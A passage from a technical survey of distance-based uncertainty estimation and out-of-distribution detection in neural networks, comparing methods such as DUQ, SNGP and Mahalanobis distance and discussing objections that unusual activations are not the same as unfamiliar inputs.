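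A more basic difficulty is choosing which input distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images means distance between pixel values. Moving a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left can change more pixel values than replacing the cat with a dog in the same pose. Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds to favour meaningful differences, since the upper bound limits sensitivity to small disturbances. But the lower bound also applies to meaningless changes, which a good classifier should ignore.

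### Later tests of distance-preserving training

In their original tests, DUQ matched or beat ensembles of networks on pairs such as CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and SNGP was competitive with ensembles on images and on user requests to a chatbot. However, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train properly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation helped. On the house numbers, DUQ then came close to DDU on average (88.7 compared with 89.6), but its results varied about four times as much.

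Spectral normalisation may add little. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. For an ordinary version of the network, the AUROC on the house numbers was 0.941 with normalisation and 0.945 without, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.884 both times. DDU's own tests had shown similarly small differences, according to the paper. The limit was set at 3, well above 1, so these results are evidence against the loose constraint that people use, but don't show whether a strict one would help.

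*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that stricter constraints can reduce feature collapse, but the gains are inconsistent across unfamiliar datasets. Loosening the constraint made the network behave like one with residual connections alone, which suggests that those connections provide much of the benefit. In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024), SNGP with $c=0.1$ couldn't fully separate training points from unfamiliar ones even in the two-crescent problem. The paper attributes this to the looseness of the bound and proposes layers with tighter bounds.

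*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further and argues that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse, because they concentrate activations around their mean. But the theorem supporting this claim limits only the absolute spread. Halving every activation halves the spread but leaves the ratios between distances unchanged, so a score that adjusts for scale would not change.

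Nguyen and colleagues note that the constraints can also make classification harder by forcing a network to represent differences that don't affect the label. Methods that work on any trained network avoid this problem and can use large pretrained models, which few people could afford to retrain.

### Unusual activations and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues reject using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a distance score measures whether an input produces unusual activations, not whether it comes from a different source. A rare image from a familiar class can produce unusual activations, and an image from a new class can produce ordinary ones. They argue that no refinement of the score will fix this, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish other classes.

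To measure the gap, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. They treat this classifier's error as irreducible. Even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set chosen to contain new classes that resemble ImageNet's.

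The oracle is limited to flat boundaries, so "irreducible" is too strong. If familiar activations lay on a circle and unfamiliar ones at its centre, no flat boundary could separate them, but distance to the nearest neighbour would separate them perfectly. The oracle is still a useful benchmark, and the best of the six practical scores tested consistently fell short of it.

Much of that shortfall came from directions that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose a smaller set of directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which familiar activations vary most, which requires no unfamiliar images. On convolutional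 networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not by enough to reach the leading group.

A better description of the familiar data doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Suppose familiar inputs come from a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by their distance from a point far to the left gives 0.92, even though that point is a poor description of the familiar data. This works because larger values always get higher scores, and the unfamiliar inputs happen to have larger values on average. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a ResNet-50. As they moved the shared covariance towards the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fitted familiar activations less well but detected unfamiliar images better.

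The probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on how common it is among unfamiliar inputs as well as among familiar ones, and only the second can be estimated from familiar data. Adding a "none of the above" class, trained on examples of other things, supplies some of the missing information. In a test by Li and colleagues, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

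The objection shows that distance isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can still be useful. Unusual activations and unfamiliar inputs coincide often enough for neighbour distance to reach an AUROC of about 0.88 across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks, and that result doesn't come from flagging images that are hard for the network to classify. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A network that has learned to tell dogs from cats is less likely to give them the same activations.

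Some unfamiliar inputs may also not deserve a warning. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' two-coordinate example, whether to flag the input (1, 1000) depends on what the ignored coordinate measures. An abnormal medical measurement is worth flagging, but the network is right to ignore something irrelevant, such as the temperature on a distant planet. The same doubt applies to one of Li and colleagues' tests. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answered so confidently that output-based scores accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so many of those answers may have been right.

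This defence doesn't cover the dogs that the network mistook for cats, where the lost information mattered and distance gave almost no warning. A threshold can't fix such failures. We can set it to flag only 5% of held-out familiar images, but the share of unfamiliar images it misses depends on images that nobody has collected. People can also optimise inputs to look typical to such detectors.
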